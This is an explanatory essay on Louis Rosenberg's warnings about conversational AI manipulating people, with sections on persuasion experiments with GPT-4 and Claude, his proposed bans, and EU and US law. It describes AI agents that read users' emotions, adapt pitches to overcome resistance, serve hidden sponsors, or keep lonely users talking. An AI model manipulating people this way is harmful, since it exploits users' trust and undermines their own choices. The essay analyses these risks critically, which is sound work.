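Rosenberg had already combined the metaverse and AI in his fiction. His own list of *Writings* includes *UPGRADE*, a 2012 graphic novel about an AI-powered metaverse that destroys humanity. When he turned to chatbots in 2023, he was therefore partly returning to the talking advertisement of 2005, which had by then become possible to build.

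### An uneven match

The 2025 chapter lists seven "asymmetries" between a person and a conversational agent. Three concern the information each has about the other. The agent may have data on the person's tastes and politics, detect their mood as they speak, and keep a record of which arguments worked last time. The person learns almost nothing in return, because the agent's face and feelings are made up. Someone who meets a different character in every shop might be dealing with the same system each time.

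Three more asymmetries concern ability. Rosenberg expects agents to draw on far more information than a person can check, to know more sales tactics, and eventually to reason better. The last asymmetry is in the person's attitude, because people who believe an assistant is smarter than they are may stop questioning it.

Rosenberg goes too far when he writes that several of these have no equivalent between humans. Car dealers keep records on their customers, and a salesperson's warmth may be as artificial as an avatar's. To the objection that salespeople already read emotions and adjust their tactics, he replies that AI can detect fleeting expressions and changes in blood flow that no human would notice. This is the weaker part of his case because it is quite uncertain whether such signs reveal feelings. His point about memory is stronger, since no salesperson can remember every conversation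 with millions of customers. Nor can a salesperson change age and accent from one customer to the next.

Others object that AI will never persuade as well as a skilled human. Rosenberg answers that companies will train it in psychology and sales, and that DeepMind's DeepNash learned to bluff people at the board game Stratego in 2022. But DeepNash bluffs by moving pieces and doesn't have to persuade anyone with words. Meta's Cicero, from the same year, would have been a better example because it negotiated with human players in plain English in the game Diplomacy.

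### Borrowing the customer's face

One tactic he fears is a virtual spokesperson whose face subtly includes the customer's own features. In the 2023 paper, he writes that Stanford researchers blended voters' features into candidates' faces without the voters noticing, which made the voters 20% more likely to vote for those candidates.

The study is *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence* (Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2008). It includes three experiments, and the 20% probably comes from the one on the 2004 presidential election. According to a Stanford University news report, 240 potential voters saw photographs of George Bush and John Kerry a week before polling day. Software had mixed 40% of each voter's own face into Bush's picture for one group and into Kerry's for another. A third group saw the ordinary photographs.

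| Photographs | Result |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | Bush ahead by 2 points |
| Voter's face blended with Bush's | Bush ahead by 13 points |
| Voter's face blended with Kerry's | Kerry ahead by 7 points |

The leads in the last two results differ by 20 points. Each voter who switches sides changes the lead by two votes, so only about 10 voters in 100 would have to switch to produce that difference. Compared with the unaltered photographs, blending gained each candidate about five extra voters in 100. The groups were also small. If each had 80 people, chance alone could shift any of these leads by about 20 points in either direction.

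The other two experiments pointed the same way, so the effect may well be real. But Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* notes that party and policy mattered more than resemblance, and that in the pooled data blending made no difference to ratings of famous politicians such as Bush and Kerry. Blending did work for unfamiliar candidates, so this limit is less reassuring for Rosenberg's scenario than for elections, because a virtual salesperson would also be a stranger. In the 2025 chapter he drops the 20% figure and writes that adding a "small fraction" of a person's features can significantly increase trust, although 40% of a face is not a small fraction.

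### What the persuasion experiments found

Better evidence comes from recent experiments in which people talk to AI. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. Without it, GPT-4 did about as well as people did. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, writes that personalized AI content is 65% more persuasive than messages from humans or from AI without personalization. This may be a misreading of the 64.4% figure, which measures how often GPT-4 was more persuasive, not how much further it moved opinions.

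A much larger study found that personalization mattered far less. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Telling a model about the person it was talking to increased its effect by less than one point, on average, on a 100-point scale of agreement. Training models to persuade increased their effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their replies, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

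Of the asymmetries Rosenberg described, this best fits his warning that an agent could overwhelm people with facts they couldn't check in real time. The result counts against his emphasis on tailoring, though not decisively, because a few facts from a questionnaire reveal much less about a person than months of recorded reactions, and nobody in the study had a history with the chatbot.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested something close to Rosenberg's controller. In one method, the AI wrote several possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Conversations changed opinions roughly 40% to 50% more than a written message of about 200 words did. This supports Rosenberg's belief in the power of dialogue, but a conversation also lets the AI make more arguments, so adaptation may not account for the whole difference.

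Evidence now supports Rosenberg's view that AI can match a human persuader. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to talk quiz-takers into choosing particular answers, some right and some wrong. Quiz-takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's suggestions about 7.6 percentage points more often than the humans'. Claude has improved a great deal since then.

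Political views are harder to change than quiz answers, but *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, reports that chatbots changed them. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of earlier campaign advertisements. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points.

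People in all four studies typed to the AI, which could respond to their words but could not see their faces, hear their voices or measure their pulse. The experiments therefore tested a feedback loop without the sensors that set the coffeehouse example apart from a text chat. Rosenberg does cite one small experiment that used live tracking. In 2005 Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee had students in VR listen to a virtual speaker that copied their own head movements four seconds later. The students found it more persuasive than a speaker that replayed another listener's movements, but it only copied them and did not adjust its argument to their reactions.

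## Which protections did he propose, and which exist in law?

Rosenberg wants limits on how companies use headsets and smart glasses, and his proposals have become stricter over time. In 2022 he mostly wanted companies to disclose to users when they were tracking or advertising to them. By 2026 he wanted to forbid some kinds of persuasion even when the company discloses it.

### From labels to bans

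In his March 2022 paper on regulation, Rosenberg proposed that platforms should have to:

- delete detailed tracking data as soon as the virtual experience no longer needs it
- tell users what they track, such as the direction of their gaze, and how long they keep it
- limit advertising that responds to emotions, and tell users when they are using it
- put a visible mark on product placements and name the advertiser
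- identify artificial agents by sight and sound, and disclose whether an agent has something to promote and can analyse the user's emotions

Under these rules, a virtual salesperson could still read a customer's face if the platform disclosed it. Rosenberg went further in a conference talk that the technology analyst Toni Witt described the same month, backing a ban on tracking vital signs except for medical purposes and saying that agents should not be able to analyse emotions in real time.

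In *The Manipulation Problem* (April 2023), Rosenberg asked regulators to ban platforms from "closing the loop" around people for persuasive purposes. For example, he suggested barring them from tracking emotional reactions through voices, faces or other biometrics. In a column for the Center for European Policy Analysis, he also proposed barring AI systems from using people's verbal reactions to persuade them. This much wider ban would apply even to a chatbot without a camera. The chatbot could still answer a customer who types that a car costs too much, but it couldn't use that objection to improve its pitch.

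In the 2025 chapter, Rosenberg kept his proposed ban on feedback loops and added one on agents that use the user's face, voice, gestures or speech patterns. He also suggested that sponsored objects should glow or shimmer. He wanted strict rules for virtual walls that hide things like homeless encampments, but did not say what the rules should be.

Rosenberg made his strictest proposals in the January 2026 essay. He would forbid AI agents from using feedback loops to talk people into anything they had not explicitly asked for help with. Even when people ask, he would allow such loops only for medical, health and educational uses, with people opting in case by case. Agents would have to disclose when they are speaking on a sponsor's behalf, though he would rather outlaw conversational advertising.

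The move towards bans makes sense given how his scenarios changed. A label such as a shimmer works well against a virtual stranger in a football jersey, because people can see that the stranger isn't real. It does less about a voice in an earbud, which the wearer already knows is artificial. Naming the sponsor would help when the voice recommends a bar. But a sponsor could also pay for the assistant never to mention the bar next door, which would leave no remark to label.

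### A film for policymakers

Rosenberg wrote *Privacy Lost* (Rosenberg, 2023), the film about the family in the restaurant, to alert policymakers to these dangers. According to the film's website, Peter Stoel and Robert Berger directed it in a virtual studio outside Amsterdam. Minderoo Pictures, the Responsible Metaverse Alliance and the XR Guild supported it. In the film, which runs for less than three minutes, an AI uses an animated teddy bear to push the young son towards a purchase.

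In *Real guardrails in immersive technologies* (2022), an interviewer from Guernsey's data protection authority (ODPA) tells Rosenberg that the office had read his fictional story "Metaverse 2030" and found that it illustrated the issues they were trying to explain to the public.

The film shows clearly how a company might combine face reading with a sales pitch, but it is not evidence that this works, because the writer decides whether the family orders more. It also fits poorly with the 2025 chapter, where Rosenberg writes that using AI to upsell customers is not a threat to society and that the danger is using the same tactics for propaganda. His proposed ban would still cover the waiter. The teddy bear is a better argument for regulation, because young children often can't tell that someone is selling to them.

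### What the law already requires

In Europe, the main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which lawmakers amended in July 2026. In the United States, the closest rules come mostly from states and from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

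| Proposal | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Short storage of tracking data | GDPR: no longer than the purpose requires | Illinois: three-year limit for some biometric data |
| Notice of tracking | GDPR | California privacy law |
| Limits on emotion-based advertising | Notice of emotion recognition, since August 2026 | No general federal limit |
| Marked placements, named sponsor | Consumer law against hidden advertising | FTC rules against disguised advertising |
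| Disclosure of artificial agents | AI Act, since August 2026 | California: bots that deceive people to sell or win votes |
| Ban on persuasive feedback loops | Only for manipulation likely to cause significant harm | No general federal ban |
| Ban on borrowing the user's face | No specific ban | Illinois: consent for face scans |
| Ban on conversational advertising | None | Utah: limits for mental health chatbots |

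Rosenberg would make a platform delete a record of someone's gaze once it is no longer needed for the scene. The GDPR also limits storage, but its deadline depends on the company's purpose, so a company with a legal basis for using the record in advertising, such as the user's consent, can keep it longer. Illinois's list of protected biometrics includes face scans, iris scans and voiceprints, but not the way a person swings a virtual sword. California's definition of biometric information does include gait.

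Europe has largely adopted his proposal on artificial agents. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, companies must design AI systems that "interact directly" with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies must give this notice no later than the first interaction. These duties start on 2 August 2026, according to *AI Transparency*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

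A virtual waiter would clearly have to comply. The couple in the coffeehouse are a harder case, because they talk to each other, so a company could argue that they never interact directly with the listener. A separate duty covers deepfakes, but the Act defines those as content resembling existing people, objects, places, entities or events, and the couple are invented. The Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated images in a machine-readable format, but that would not help the listener unless his glasses displayed the mark.

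In law, emotion recognition means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a recording of someone's face, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A chatbot that detects frustration in typed words is therefore not covered. The AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it counts as high-risk, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the duties for such systems until 2 December 2027. For now, a company in Europe can lawfully use a virtual salesperson that infers customers' emotions from their faces, if the company informs the customers and complies with the GDPR.

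Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain manipulative practices, is the part of the law closest to Rosenberg's central proposal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers widened the original ban on "subliminal techniques" to include manipulative and deceptive ones, and the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. But according to the explanatory text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, it covers only systems that materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The same passage warns that virtual reality could make manipulation easier, and says common and lawful advertising is not harmful manipulation in itself.

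So a fake passer-by who sends a fan to a sports bar would probably not break Article 5, since the fan loses only the price of a beer, but a fake couple who talked someone into a ruinous car loan might. In his CEPA column, Rosenberg complained that the AI Act dealt with conversational manipulation only "peripherally". That now understates the Act's reach, but he is right that it does not ban the feedback loop itself. Authorities have also not shown how they would apply the Act's bans. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement.

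Utah has gone furthest towards his latest proposal, but only for mental health chatbots. Its 2025 law requires them to label advertisements in a conversation and disclose the sponsor. It also forbids companies to choose or tailor advertisements based on what someone tells the chatbot, except advertisements for the chatbot itself. This bans closing the loop for advertisers but still lets the chatbot adapt its support to the user.

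### A tutor, a salesperson and a companion

A general ban would have to separate harmful feedback loops from useful ones, and the two can look alike. For example, an AI tutor might respond to a pupil's wrong answer about fractions by showing a diagram, then move to an easier problem if the pupil still gets it wrong. Rosenberg's 2026 rule would allow this if the pupil had opted in. He also thinks tutors might benefit from mirroring a pupil's gestures and speech rhythm. European law is stricter in that schools generally can't use a tutor that infers boredom from a pupil's face. The European ban refers to education institutions, so it may not cover an app a parent buys for home use.

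A sales agent follows much the same steps. A buyer says that a car is too expensive, and the agent starts talking about monthly payments. Rosenberg would prohibit this even if the buyer had asked for help choosing a car, because shopping is not on his list of permitted uses. This prohibition seems too broad. Many people would want an agent that asks about their budget and rules out cars they can't afford, and it need not try to talk them into anything. This objection doesn't apply to an agent that earns a commission on one model, though it might ask the same questions.

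The third case involves no sponsor. Suppose a companion app has learned that when a user says goodnight, a sad reply keeps them talking for another ten minutes. The user wanted company but did not ask to be kept up late. Rosenberg's ban would apply because its wording covers any action a person is talked into, though the company might claim the health exemption by presenting the app as a treatment for loneliness. Article 5 may fit this case better than it fits ordinary selling, because it takes account of harm that builds up over time. California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, is milder. It requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards that encourage heavier use.

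A regulator could not tell these three systems apart by reading transcripts, because in each one the AI notices resistance and tries something else. They differ in their goal, *r* in the thermostat equation, and the evidence for that is mostly inside the company. A regulator would need to know what the developers trained the system to achieve, which metrics they use to decide whether a new version is better, and who pays when the user says yes. Rosenberg's exemption for education would treat a tutor that its developers judge by test scores a month later the same as one they judge by minutes of use, even though the second has more in common with the companion app.

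European regulators have some of the powers they would need. The 2026 amendment lets the EU's AI Office demand information from companies and inspect them, mainly when the same company builds both the model and the service that uses it. But the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires an assessment of each case, which would be slow across thousands of apps. Company records might also reveal nothing if a model had learned to persuade without anyone setting that as a goal. A regulator would then have to test the system on people, as researchers did in the persuasion experiments.

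Rosenberg's narrower suggestion from 2023, to bar platforms from tracking emotional reactions, would be easier to enforce because an inspector can check whether data from the eye tracker reaches the sales software. But the chatbots in the persuasion experiments used only text, so this ban would miss the kind of persuasion with the best evidence behind it.

### The case for waiting

In his 2022 paper, Rosenberg acknowledges one objection to strict rules, from the Yale law professor Jack Balkin, who accepts that social media companies need some oversight but warns that aggressive regulation could damage free speech. Adam Thierer and Jonathan Camp made a broader case for restraint in *Permissionless Innovation and Immersive Technology*, a 2017 paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. They argued that governments should generally let developers experiment and should deal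 with harms as they appear, using existing law where possible, because rules based on imagined worst cases could prevent useful products.

The free speech objection has become more serious as Rosenberg has moved from proposing disclosure rules to proposing bans. Under a test the US Supreme Court set out in 1980, a government that restricts truthful advertising for a lawful product must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. American courts are more tolerant of rules that require advertisers to disclose facts. A ban on all conversational advertising would therefore be vulnerable, since a judge could ask why clearly naming the sponsor was not enough.

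Rosenberg replies that waiting is also risky, because manipulation could become "difficult or impossible to unwind" once it is built into the infrastructure and business models of the metaverse. Immersive media may also affect people more powerfully than the screens that existing law was written for. UCLA ITLP's *Governing XR* (2024) reports that emotional responses to sensory cues can be stronger in an immersive setting, and that people remember immersive experiences better than ordinary video.

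The Digital Omnibus is an example of what he fears. Its high-risk duties will generally not apply to a system already on the market before December 2027 unless the company later significantly changes its design. A company that starts selling an emotion-reading product before then can therefore avoid duties that a later competitor has to meet. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, which also suggests that time is short. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Quick Takes* criticised the plan under the headline "Trading Human Rights for Ad Dollars".

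His own record, though, shows the risk of writing detailed rules too soon. A metaverse law based on his 2022 paper would have concentrated on avatars and virtual soft drinks, just before he decided that chatbots were the greater danger. Lawmakers can also act once a harm is visible. When apps that make fake nude images spread, the EU added them to Article 5, with effect from 2 December 2026. But the change came too late for the people in the images, and no major company depended on those apps for most of its revenue, as Meta depends on advertising. The AI Act's disclosure duty avoids part of the problem because it covers any AI system that talks to people, whether through a headset, a phone or an earbud.

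### Would paying help?

Rosenberg also proposed paid subscriptions, which need no new law. He argued in 2022 that if people paid for immersive platforms, companies would lose much of their reason to monitor and manipulate them. He expected at least a small share of users to pay for a safer metaverse, which would encourage entrepreneurs to build one. In his talk that March, he conceded that subscriptions would shut many people out.

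Early evidence from smart glasses is discouraging. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, according to *Things That Don't Mix Well* (2026) from ExchangeWire, an advertising trade publication. Owners had paid hundreds of dollars for the hardware, but contractors who reviewed footage from the glasses still saw people undressing. ExchangeWire mocked Meta's defence as "It's in the T&C". In October 2025, Meta also announced that it would begin using people's conversations with its AI, including those held through its glasses, to choose which ads they see, initially excluding the EU and Britain.

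Rosenberg could answer that these customers bought a device, not the ad-free subscription he had in mind. But a monthly fee doesn't guarantee a service without advertising either. OpenAI's advertising test included Go, its cheapest paid plan, as well as the free version of ChatGPT. Rosenberg now expects companies to sell wearable AI "for a low monthly fee", and in the same essay he warns that a sponsor may be steering it.

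Even a company with no advertisers might have to collect a lot of data. Willison (2026) quotes the technology journalist Nilay Patel, who argues that AR glasses need a camera that records continuously and must send the footage to the cloud, because no chip that fits in the frame is both powerful and efficient enough to process it. The alternative Patel sees is a device the size of a Vision Pro with a separate battery. If he is right, subscribers would still send the company everything they look at, and their privacy would depend on how soon it deleted the footage.

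Meta has already tried selling privacy by subscription on its older platforms. In November 2023 it began offering Europeans Facebook and Instagram without advertisements for a monthly fee. People who didn't pay had to accept personalised advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million, ruling that it should also have offered a free version that used less personal data.
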